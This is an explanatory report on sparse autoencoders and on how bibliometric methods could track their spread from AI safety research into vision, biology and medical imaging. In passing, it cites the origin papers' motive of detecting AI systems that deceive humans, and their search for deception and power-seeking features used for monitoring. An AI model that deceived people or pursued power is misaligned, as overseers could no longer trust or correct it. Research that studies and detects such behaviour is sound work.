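# Bibliometric mapping of sparse autoencoder adoption across research fields, 2024 to 2026

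## What sparse autoencoders are and where their use on trained models began

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of another, already trained network as a short list of features. People can often name what a feature represents, such as Arabic script or legal language. AI safety researchers brought the method to language models between 2022 and 2024, hoping to check what a model computes as well as what it outputs. Researchers in computer vision, computational biology, medical imaging and recommender systems then adopted it. Bibliometrics, the study of a literature through its publication records and reference lists, can show when the method reached a field, who writes about it there, and whether they cite the safety research. They may cite other work instead, because the mathematics is decades older than its use on language models.

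### Neurons, concepts and superposition

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and recomputes that list layer by layer. These numbers are the model's activations. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Noting what each neuron responds to sometimes shows what the model computes, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers then call it polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

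The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons instead of its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated lists of values for n made-up concepts, x, and trained a network to compress each list into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five concepts, two dimensions and all the concepts constantly present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the concepts became rare, it stored extra ones in directions that partly overlapped. Overlap makes one active concept look like a little of another, but rare concepts seldom coincide and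 the ReLU filters out small amounts of noise, so storing the extra concepts can still reduce the overall error.

It is less clear how much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a case of polysemanticity without superposition. A network with a single on-or-off neuron must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. According to a recent survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Papers that introduce SAEs as the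 cure for superposition therefore rely on a plausible hypothesis.

### How the autoencoder works

The researcher runs the model over a large body of data, saves the activations at one layer, and trains the SAE on them. This does not change the model. For one activation vector x, the calculation is as follows.

1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b, multiplies by a matrix E, adds a second offset c and applies the ReLU: f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c).
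2. The result, f, is the hidden layer. It is usually much wider than x, but only a few of its entries should differ from zero at once.
3. The decoder rebuilds the input from those few entries: x̂ = Df + b. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activations, and a hidden unit together with its direction is a feature (many papers also use the word for the concept itself).
4. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make the loss small: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ). The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the hidden values times a weight λ that the researcher picks.

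The two terms trade off against each other. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a large λ discards information, while a small λ leaves so many features active that they become hard to interpret.

A small example shows what the penalty does. Take a model that keeps only two numbers per token and has to store three concepts. It can place them 120 degrees apart: Korean text at (1, 0), HTTP requests at (−0.5, 0.87) and academic citations at (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE with three hidden units has found those directions, and the model now reads Korean text at strength 2, so that x = (2, 0). With λ = 1 and the offsets at zero, three possible sets of hidden values score like this:

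| Hidden values (Korean, HTTP, citations) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The first two rows both rebuild the input perfectly, so they differ only in their penalty. The true description, which is Korean text and nothing else, has a lower penalty than the muddled one. The third row scores better than both because the SAE does best when it identifies the right concept but understates its strength, a flaw known as shrinkage.

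If a passage contains Korean text at strength 2 and an HTTP request at strength 1, its activation vector is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87). A simple encoder that measures how far this vector reaches along each direction gets 1.5 for Korean, 0 for HTTP requests and −1.5 for citations, which the ReLU turns into 0, so it misses the HTTP request. Directions in a real model have far more dimensions and overlap less, but this does not entirely remove the problem. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, tested several SAEs on images of handwritten digits and found that one-pass encoders like this one favour directions nearly at right angles, which limits their ability to extract correlated features.

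Instead of using a penalty, the encoder in the TopK variant keeps the k largest hidden values and sets the others to zero. This lets the researcher set the number of active features directly and avoids shrinking the values that are kept.

### The origin set

Six works from 2022 to 2024 took the method from a suggestion to use on commercial language models. They form the origin set, which can be compared with the reference lists of later papers in other fields.

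Elhage and colleagues studied superposition largely because they wanted to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, "to make claims about the safety of AI systems". They reasoned that a complete list of a model's features would help to show that it will never deliberately deceive anyone, but that superposition makes such a list hard to obtain. They saw three possible solutions: training models without superposition, finding the hidden directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combining the two. The second approach became the SAE programme.

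Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge took up the idea within three months in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They generated artificial activations from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and tested whether an SAE could recover those directions. It could, which somewhat surprised them, and it still came close when they made the hidden layer up to eight times as wide as the number of true directions. The diagnostic plots for a small language model looked different from those for the artificial data, and they drew no firm conclusion. They ended the report by asking whether to continue the project "in light of our AI safety goals". Sharkey later reviewed the report and pointed out the shrinkage problem. A reader replied with the same calculation as in the table above, where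 2 becomes 1.5.

Two teams then applied the method to language models and published within weeks of each other. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature from passages where it was active, and the feature was scored by how well GPT-3.5 could use that description to predict its activity on other passages. SAE features outscored the model's own dimensions and the directions that older statistical methods find, though by very little in the last layer. The SAE's reconstruction also lost a good deal of information. Substituting it for the real activations at one layer of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. The team's stated worry was that "AIs might deceive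 humans in order to accomplish undesirable goals", and they hoped for a list of features complete enough to rule such behaviour out. A training run took under an hour on a single graphics card, so almost any university group in any field could use the method, which probably mattered for its later adoption.

Bricken and colleagues studied a smaller model in more depth, with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion activation vectors and examined one run, with 4,096 features, in detail. These included features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons scored the features much higher. The number of features found depended partly on the size chosen for the SAE. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as text, while one with 4,096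 had three and one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues suggest monitoring a model for particular features as one possible use. In its announcement, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic calls this line of research "one of our longest-term research bets on AI safety".

The last two works are about scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They looked for features connected with deception, power-seeking, flattery and bias, and showed that turning these up or down changes what the model writes. They acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous test of whether features faithfully capture the model's computation. At OpenAI, Leo Gao and eight co-authors applied SAEs to GPT-4 in *Scaling and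 evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which Shu and colleagues credit with the TopK SAE. Its last-listed author, Jeffrey Wu, also links the paper to safety work, having earlier reproduced the basic results of Elhage and colleagues as a member of OpenAI's Alignment team.

| Work | Authors' affiliations | First appeared as |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Anthropic, Harvard | Web article, September 2022 |
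| Conjecture | Conjecture | Forum post, December 2022 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | EleutherAI, MATS (a training programme in AI safety), Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research | arXiv paper, September 2023 |
| Bricken and colleagues | Anthropic | Web article, October 2023 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Anthropic | Web article, May 2024 |
| Gao and co-authors | OpenAI | arXiv paper, June 2024 |

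Four of the six works first appeared outside the formats that citation indexes handle best. Even the paper by Cunningham and colleagues circulates under two first authors, because the version in the proceedings of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, is listed as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

### Sparse coding before 2022

The idea of describing data with a few elements from a large learned set comes from neuroscience. In 1996 and 1997, Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the papers on sparse coding that nearly all later work cites. In the second, they consider whether V1, the first visual area of the cortex, uses an "overcomplete" set, one with more elements than dimensions. Computer scientists call the same problem dictionary learning. Elhage and colleagues point out that neuroscientists usually think of neurons as the sparse code for a stimulus, whereas interpretability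 researchers treat neurons as dense data and look for a sparse code behind them.

Classical sparse coding is slow because an algorithm has to search for the best few dictionary items for every new input. An SAE replaces this search with a single pass through the encoder. This approach is older than language models. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey's k-sparse autoencoder, which Costa and colleagues date to 2014, already kept only the k largest hidden values, as TopK SAEs do now.

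Language researchers had also used these tools to break word embeddings into sparse parts. A word embedding is a vector that stands for a word, learned from the words that appear near it. Bricken and colleagues cite work led by Faruqui and by Arora, which used sparse coding, and a 2018 paper by Subramanian's group, which used a sparse autoencoder. By any ordinary definition, Subramanian's group trained an SAE on another model's representations, four years before the first work in the origin set. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

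### The dispute over credit, and what a citation then counts

The excitement of 2023 irritated some researchers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that study the insides of language models, an older one in natural language processing (NLP) and a newer one that grew largely out of AI safety, and quotes complaints from the older one. Jacob Andreas referred to "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training small classifiers on a model's activations to see what information the activations hold. Saxon wrote of people who "don't meaningfully engage" with the literature of the NLP conferences, and Yonatan Belinkov objected that a paper "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years.

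These quotations are weaker evidence against the origin set than they seem. Belinkov was writing about a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling models through their representations, and Andreas was writing about probing. On SAEs in particular, Saphra and Wiegreffe make the milder claim that sparse encoding is "another longstanding interest" of NLP interpretability, citing seven papers from 2018 to 2023.

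The origin works differ in how well they acknowledge the research on that list. Cunningham and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field, Yun's transformer paper and only one of the seven, a study of sparse attention. They don't cite the work on sparse word embeddings or the k-sparse autoencoder. Their remark that a "limited number of previous works" had learned such dictionaries in pretrained models is accurate for whole language models but seems weak if word embeddings count. The critics have a reasonable case against this paper. Bricken and colleagues discuss the embedding work by name, including two of the seven, cite Makhzani and Frey, and say that the decomposition they use is not new. Elhage and colleagues write that "Feature superposition isn't a novel idea" and trace it to Arora's work on word embeddings.

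Elhage and colleagues make a narrower claim to novelty, which is that they directly demonstrated superposition in networks where the right answer is known. Bricken and colleagues emphasize having more features than neurons. By their account, Yun's dictionary had fewer elements than dimensions, and research on "disentangling" representations usually looks for no more factors than there are dimensions. Bricken and colleagues also deliberately chose an SAE, the weaker algorithm, because it is built much like the model's own layers, while a classical sparse-coding search might recover information from the activations that the model itself cannot read. These differences are real, but they concern the method's target and scale more than its mathematics.

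Credit has been less disputed within the safety community. Bricken and colleagues write that Sharkey's team "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach". Trenton Bricken had commented on a draft of the Conjecture post and, according to the forum post *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, replicated its toy results at Anthropic. Sharkey estimates that the post probably sped up the work on superposition by between a few days and four months, which suggests that others would soon have made the same progress without it.

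Because the method predates 2022, a later paper that trains an SAE and cites none of the six works has not necessarily left out its source. Costa and colleagues list applications of sparse representations in genomics from 2006 and in medical imaging from 2007, so a biologist or radiologist who cites Olshausen and Field may be citing a tradition that their own field has known for well over a decade. They may also have learned the method from an Anthropic web article and cited the older, more respectable work instead. Citation counts cannot distinguish these two cases because the reference lists would look the same.

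A citation of the origin set is better evidence, but it shows only that the citing authors knew of the recent programme, in which researchers take a trained model, leave it unchanged, save its activations, fit a wide SAE, and read the features one at a time. It does not show that they read the cited work closely. Costa and colleagues, who know the older line well, cite *Toy Models of Superposition* as a source for the ReLU SAE, although that article only proposed looking for the hidden directions after training, and others supplied the SAEs. Citation counts therefore measure how many papers acknowledge the origin set as a source, and a low count in a field is hard to interpret without knowing whether its papers cite the older line instead.

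## How the spread can be counted, and where counts go wrong

Bibliometric studies combine performance analysis and science mapping, to use the terms in *Design Perspective on Materials Experience* (2026), a study of design research. Performance analysis measures output, which for SAEs means the number of papers per field and year, and the journals and conferences that publish them. Science mapping traces links, such as citation links from a paper to each work on its reference list and co-authorship links between people who wrote a paper together. Citation links matter more for tracking the spread of a method, because a radiologist can learn to train an SAE from a paper without meeting the people who wrote it.

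Nobody appears to have published a map of SAE adoption across computer vision, computational biology, medical imaging and recommender systems. The closest in subject is *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey that collected 199 records up to 12 October 2026 and kept 138 studies. It deals mainly with language models and sorts the studies by technique and purpose, not by citations. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of 13,000 studies of how AI models work, but uses it to give a team of AI agents ideas for new experiments. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability, the wider field to which SAEs belong, at three venues in 2025. That is 3.7 times as many as the year before, but the paper has no separate figure for SAEs.

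The best template for the missing map of sparse autoencoder adoption is *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (Pugh, Crossley and Hamis, 2026), which studies a different method. Agent-based models simulate many separate agents, such as cells, animals or people, that follow rules and interact. Ecologists, epidemiologists and cancer researchers all use them, with much the same mathematics. Pugh and colleagues took 22,936 articles from Web of Science, a subscription index, and used a small language model to sort them by subfield from their abstracts. They then labelled 75 abstracts from each predicted subfield by hand, and agreed with the model on 93% of the ecology papers, 95% of the epidemiology papers and all the cancer papers.

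Among the biology articles, ecology papers gave 83% of their citations to other ecology papers. The equivalent rates were 81% for epidemiology and 69% for cancer research. Because ecologists have far more papers of their own to cite, Pugh and colleagues estimated the rates expected by chance. They shuffled the subfield labels 1,000 times among papers from the same year, leaving the citation links unchanged. With shuffled labels, the rates were 58% to 65% for ecology, 12% to 16% for epidemiology, and 2% to 5% for cancer research. Relative to chance, cancer researchers cite their own subfield the most heavily, although their raw rate is the lowest. Comparisons of SAE papers in computer vision, a huge field, with those in recommender systems need the same correction for size.

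The abbreviation "SAE" covers two methods, so a search for papers about one also returns papers about the other. Agent-based modelling has the opposite problem. Ecologists mostly write "individual-based model" where the other two groups write "agent-based model", so a search for only one term misses papers.

### Two methods with one abbreviation

In many medical and engineering papers, SAE stands for stacked autoencoder. To build one, a researcher trains an autoencoder on raw data, trains a second on the hidden layer of the first, and puts a classifier on top. The researcher then uses labelled examples to tune the whole stack for a task such as diagnosis. Researchers often add a sparsity penalty to each layer, so they also call the result a sparse autoencoder.

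Song, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Using Deep Learning for Classification of Lung Nodules on Computed Tomography Images*, define their stacked autoencoder as "a multilayer sparse autoencoder". It takes the 784 pixels of a small scan image, narrows them to 256 values and then to 64, and labels the nodule as benign or malignant with 82.59% accuracy. The safety researchers instead feed in the activity of another model, make the hidden layer wider than the input, and try to name what the hidden units represent.

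A false match is harder to catch in *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which lists both "Sparse autoencoders" and "Interpretability" among its keywords. The study used brain scans of 884 people, 408 of them with autism. For each person, the team calculated how closely the activity of each pair of brain regions rises and falls together, and selected 1,000 of these values. A stacked sparse autoencoder reduced them to 500 and then to 100, and a classifier used the result to tell the two groups apart with 98.2% accuracy. The team then compared seven interpretability methods for finding which brain connections had influenced the classifier, none of which is an SAE. The sparse autoencoder in this paper is part of the model being explained, whereas the later method uses one to explain another model.

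The word "stacked" in the title identifies some false matches, such as *Breath analysis based early gastric cancer classification from deep stacked sparse autoencoder* (Aslam, Xue and colleagues, 2021), which looked for stomach cancer in the breath of 200 volunteers. A date filter would remove that paper but not the one on autism. The older meaning is also still in use. For example, *Waveform-Prediction Augmentation and Deep Manifold Learning Enable Imbalanced Fault Diagnosis*, a 2026 paper on rotating machinery, spells out SAE as stacked autoencoder.

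The following search rule, applied to titles, abstracts and author keywords, excludes all four papers:

- Require "sparse autoencoder" or "sparse auto-encoder" in full, in the singular or plural. The abbreviation alone is not enough.
- Require a sign that there is another model to study, such as "embeddings", "activations", "foundation model", "language model" or "vision transformer".
- Exclude "stacked" and "softmax classifier".
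- Read the methods of whatever remains, and keep a paper only if the autoencoder's input comes from inside another trained model.

The lung paper fails at the first step because its abstract contains only the abbreviation. The autism and breath papers contain both excluded terms. The exclusions should not extend to reference lists, because papers that use the newer method sometimes cite the older one. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a paper on SAEs for specialized domains, cites a "deep sparse autoencoder" that detects computer network intrusions, so a filter that rejected every paper citing such classifiers would wrongly exclude it.

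Adding "monosemantic" or "superposition" to the required words would return far fewer irrelevant papers, but it would bias the count. The origin set made these words popular, so researchers who use them are more likely to have read it. The measured citation rate would be high partly because the search favored papers likely to cite the origin set.

### Works that indexes miss or split

Once a search has found the right papers, their citations still have to be linked to the works they cite. Most citation databases do this by matching each entry in a reference list to a record of the cited work. This works smoothly for a journal article with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register. The three web articles and the forum post in the origin set have been harder to match.

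Templeton and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Anthropic's website on 21 May 2024 but did not post it to arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, until 28 May 2026. In the meantime, authors had no arXiv record to cite. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a paper on small language models that came out a month before the posting, gives a web address instead. A database that takes its dates from arXiv would now date the work to 2026, later than many of the papers that cite it. Unless the database merges the two versions, it will also split the citations between them.

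*Towards Monosemanticity* apparently still has no arXiv version. In June 2026, *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* cited it as an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series, and gave the web address. LessWrong's index page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* also lists a link post for the article, which people could cite instead. Citations to *Toy Models of Superposition* should be easier to count because it was posted to arXiv in the month it was published.

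The three large free databases handle citations of web articles differently. OpenAlex links a citation only if it can match the reference to a work in its own catalogue, which it builds largely from DOI registrations and repositories, so it can miss citations of web articles. Semantic Scholar extracts references from the text of papers and can show those it fails to match, but it doesn't count them in the cited work's total. Google Scholar is the most inclusive and creates entries even for works it has found only in reference lists, but it may create several entries for the same work if authors word the reference differently.

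Errors in a cited title can also cause counts to miss works that have a proper record. The Prolepsis paper cites Cunningham and colleagues under the title "Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable linguistic features in language models". The word "linguistic" is not in the real title, so a program that looks for exact titles would miss the citation, though a person reading the list would recognize it. A reader can also count the Conjecture report without a database record, because *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) cites it by title among ordinary papers.

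Subscription databases can cover even less. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a keyword search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 23 publications for 2024. The growth rate in *Topical Phase Transitions* implies that three venues alone published about 27 papers on the topic that year. The two counts define the topic differently and needn't match, but an entire database should hold far more papers than three venues. Such a search is therefore a poor guide to when a method arrived in a field, particularly if the early papers were preprints.

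### Which year, and out of how many

A paper's preprint and published version can appear in different years, so a count that combines preprints and proceedings may include the paper twice. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), a study of two communities in AI research, appeared as a preprint in December 2025, and its published version is dated 15 July 2026. The October 2026 survey of SAEs in NLP merged five such pairs among its 199 records. Roytburg and Miller left arXiv out of their own data, partly because of double counting and partly because preprints have not passed peer review.

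The preprint year is a better guide than the publication year to when SAEs reached a field, since other researchers can read and copy the work as soon as the preprint is out. Publication years would also distort comparisons between fields, because journals often take longer than conferences to review a paper. Medicine could seem to have adopted the method later than computer vision even if both had started in the same month. The publication record is still useful for judging whether a field's own reviewers and editors have accepted the method. It therefore makes sense to date a paper by its first public version and take the venue from its latest one.

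The number of papers on a topic can rise because a venue is publishing more papers overall, so counts should be divided by the venue's total. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) puts submissions to the conference at 19,525, up 68% from 11,603 in 2025. Accepted papers rose 45%, from 3,704 to 5,357. If ICLR had accepted 30 papers on SAEs in 2025 and 45 in 2026, their number would have grown by 50%, but their share of accepted papers would have barely changed, from 0.81% to 0.84%. Counts of accepted papers should be divided by all accepted papers, since dividing them by submissions would show a fall from 0.26% to 0.23% because the conference became more selective.

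*A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) makes the same point about comparisons between fields, where citation counts need adjusting for the number of papers each field produces. ICLR publishes its totals, but there is no agreed total for computational biology or medical imaging, whose papers are scattered over journals, conferences and preprint servers. The share of SAE papers that cite the safety research can be calculated without a field total because its denominator is the number of SAE papers, but it cannot show how common the method has become within a field.

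### Two studies of neighbouring literatures

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tested a criticism sometimes made of interpretability research, that it has little effect on how people build language systems. They started with all the papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, and used Semantic Scholar to add the works that these papers cite and the works that cite them, which produced a graph of 185,384 papers. They took the subfields of the original papers from the conference tracks and trained a classifier to assign the rest from titles and abstracts. The classifier was mediocre at telling all the subfields apart, but it recognized interpretability work with 78% accuracy on one test set and 88% on another.

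A few famous papers can dominate an average, so the team compared subfields by the probability that a random interpretability paper has more citations than a random paper from another track. That probability was 57.1% for machine translation papers from 2023. Interpretability ranked above every track that year except ethics and large language models, and most of its citations came from outside the subfield.

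These citations were often shallow, however. Authors cited the influential interpretability papers mostly as background, less often for their methods and least often to compare results. Among the 50 most cited papers from other subfields, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work, according to Semantic Scholar's automatic labels. Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP. Of the respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said that it gave them research ideas, so citation counts also miss some influence.

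The study is out of date as evidence about SAEs because its conference papers end in 2023, the year in which the method was first applied to language models at any scale. The study also acknowledges that it may have missed influential work on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's blog. This gap is small for most of NLP, but for SAEs it would cover at least half of the origin set.

Roytburg and Miller instead examined how much researchers in AI safety, who study the control of advanced systems and catastrophic risks, collaborate with researchers in AI ethics, who study fairness, accountability and present harms. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and compiled 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. On 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but they also matched 41% of the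 papers that were not about safety and 56% of those that were not about ethics. Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model to filter the matches, which reduced them from nearly 12,000 to 6,442.

The safety keywords include "interpretability", "testing" and "validation", which helps to explain the false matches. They also make this method unsuitable for finding SAE papers that mention safety, because a radiology paper would match on "interpretability" even if it never mentioned AI safety. The language model would instead miss relevant papers, because its instructions were to reject those that merely apply AI to another domain, as most adopters of SAEs outside machine learning do.

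The main result concerns homophily, the share of co-authorship links that stay inside one community. Roytburg and Miller calculated it as follows.

1. They scored each paper by dividing its safety keywords by all its safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 makes a paper pure safety, 0 makes it pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed.
2. They scored each author in the same way across all of that author's papers.
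3. They dropped authors with only one paper, which left 4,564 of the original 20,690.
4. They linked every two authors who had written a paper together, and divided the links between authors of the same kind by all the links. A weighted version counts a pair more heavily if the two have written more papers together.

Overall, 83.1% of links joined two authors in the same group. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors. The total is higher than either group's figure because a link between the groups counts once in the total but again in each group's own figure. The three percentages are consistent with a split in which, out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. Under that split, 47 of the 64 links that involve a safety author stay inside safety, 36 of the 53 that involve an ethics author stay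 inside ethics, and 83 of all 100 stay inside a single group.

This arithmetic has no separate category for links to mixed authors, although 2,328 of the 4,564 authors are mixed. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these links out or assigned each mixed author to one side. Leaving the links out would remove the people most likely to connect the two groups and make the divide look wider than it is.

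Their other results point to a real but smaller separation. They shuffled the labels, much as Pugh and colleagues did, and found that homophily was well above chance. They also measured the share of author pairs connected by a chain of at most five co-authorship links. Such a chain connected 16.9% of the pairs with one author from each group, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. It connected only 15.0% of the pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

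Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because a joint paper is clear evidence of working together, whereas people cite for many reasons. Co-authorship suits their question but would be a weaker measure of the spread of SAEs, since a team of biologists could take the whole method from Anthropic's articles without having a co-author in AI safety. It can show whether safety researchers brought the method into a field themselves, but reference lists are needed to check whether the field acknowledges where the method came from.

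### The rule for counting

The count covers about eight papers per field, from both 2025 and 2026. Each paper trains an SAE on another model's activations or embeddings, or applies one to them. The search uses the field's own terms, such as "protein language model" or "radiology", and never the titles of papers in the origin set. A paper enters the count only if someone has read its whole reference list.

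Each paper then gets four entries. One example is *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which uses SAEs to interpret the retrieval of medical texts. It belongs to none of the field samples because it deals with text, not medical images.

| Entry | When the answer is yes | *Explanations that Transfer* |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | The reference list contains at least one work of the origin set | Yes: Elhage, Cunningham, Bricken and Gao are all there |
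| Intermediary paper | The list contains an earlier SAE paper from the same field | Yes: it has three papers on SAEs for the embeddings used in text retrieval |
| Older sparse coding | The list contains a work from before 2022 on sparse coding, dictionary learning or sparse autoencoders, other than a stacked classifier | Yes: Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder |
| Naming safety | The body of the paper mentions AI safety or alignment as a motive, source or use | Only the body can settle this, whatever the list contains |

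One matching reference is enough to show that a paper contains a relevant citation, but showing that it contains none requires the complete reference list. Partial lists must be left out of the count because citations that were never checked for would be recorded as absent.

The last entry excludes the titles of cited works. *MedSAE* (2025), which applies SAEs to a model of medical images, cites a review called *Mechanistic interpretability for AI safety*, but may cite it only for its account of the techniques and not for its account of the risks. The entry also excludes patient safety, which is a good reason for a radiologist to use an SAE but is different from Anthropic's reason.

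A paper can cite both an intermediary and an origin work, so a citation to an intermediary does not by itself show that researchers in a field have stopped using the origin works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), for example, cites Cunningham and colleagues as well as *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, an earlier paper that used SAEs to write radiology reports. A paper that cites an intermediary and none of the six origin works is stronger evidence, because its authors may know the method only through their own field.

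The count of direct citations may understate how much a field acknowledges safety research, because safety researchers kept publishing about SAEs after June 2024 and papers in other fields cite that later work too. *Resurrecting the Salmon*, for example, cites Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open models. A paper that cites Gemma Scope but nothing from the origin set gets a no for direct citation, even though its authors plainly know the recent research. A longer list of qualifying works would reduce this problem, but each addition would require a judgement about whether it counts as safety research, and that judgement would be hard to make consistently across fields.

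### How much eight papers can show

Suppose that seven of the eight papers in a field cite the origin set. The sample share is 87.5%, but the share among all the SAE papers in that field could be quite different. The textbook margin of error is no help with so few papers, since it gives a range from 65% to 110%. The Wilson interval was designed to behave better in small samples. For a share p among n papers, its two ends are

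(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.875 and n = 8, this comes to 0.753 ± 0.224, or about 53% to 98%. Other results are just as imprecise:

| Papers that cite the origin set | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 68% to 100% |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 53% to 98% |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 22% to 78% |
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 2% to 47% |

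A sample this small can show that citing the origin set is common or rare in a field, but it can't measure intermediate rates precisely. It also makes differences between fields hard to establish. If seven of eight papers cite the origin set in one field and three of eight do in another, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives a probability of about 0.12 that a gap at least this large would appear if the fields did not differ. If the counts are seven and two, the probability drops to about 0.04. But five fields give ten pairs to compare, so a gap of that size could easily appear by chance in at least one pair.

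The interval also assumes that the eight papers are a random sample, which they are not. Search engines tend to put well-cited papers first, and two papers from one laboratory may share half their references, so eight papers can contain less information than eight independent ones. But if a field has only a dozen SAE papers, eight of them cover most of it, and the true uncertainty is smaller than the formula gives.

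The most worrying bias arises because the method has more than one name. A biologist who learned about sparse dictionaries from Olshausen and Field may call the same kind of network dictionary learning and never write "sparse autoencoder" in the abstract. A search for the modern term misses that paper, which is also among the least likely to cite Anthropic or OpenAI. As estimates for everyone who uses the technique, the shares of papers that cite those labs directly are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

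## Language-model interpretability, where the method began

Sparse autoencoders spread through language-model research before other fields adopted them, and work on them moved into more formal venues as they spread. In December 2022 the newest work on the method was a forum post. By 2026 researchers were presenting papers on it at the main machine learning and NLP conferences. A radiologist looking for the method in 2024 would have found different sources from one looking in 2026, and would probably have cited different ones too.

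### From forum posts to conference proceedings

Until mid-2023, most research called mechanistic interpretability did not appear in journals or at conferences. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers shared results on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum, Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI alignment opposed publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities, while others wanted more contact with academics. The Conjecture report, an interim result posted on a forum with reader comments instead of peer review, is typical of the period.

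Anthropic's interpretability team kept publishing on the company's own website, where it posts short notes as well as long articles. In the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, the team asked readers to treat the results like those of "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. Some of the notes covered minor points that the team did not expect to write up, so anyone who built on them had nothing more formal to cite.

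The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place in 2024 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The announcement, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024*, describes the event as "a lagging indicator" of the field's academic legitimacy. The organisers offered prizes and welcomed software, datasets and negative results as well as papers. Reviewers did not know the authors' names. Authors could still publish the same work elsewhere, but the organisers turned away papers already accepted at a peer-reviewed conference.

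They later dropped that restriction. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's call for papers for the 2026 edition in Seoul, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, they invited papers already accepted at ICML itself, so a count that adds workshop papers to conference papers will include some of them twice. Submissions more than doubled from the previous edition, at NeurIPS seven months earlier, but that count includes a noticeable share that the programme chairs thought resembled "AI slop". The chairs often read an abstract three times without finding out what it claimed.

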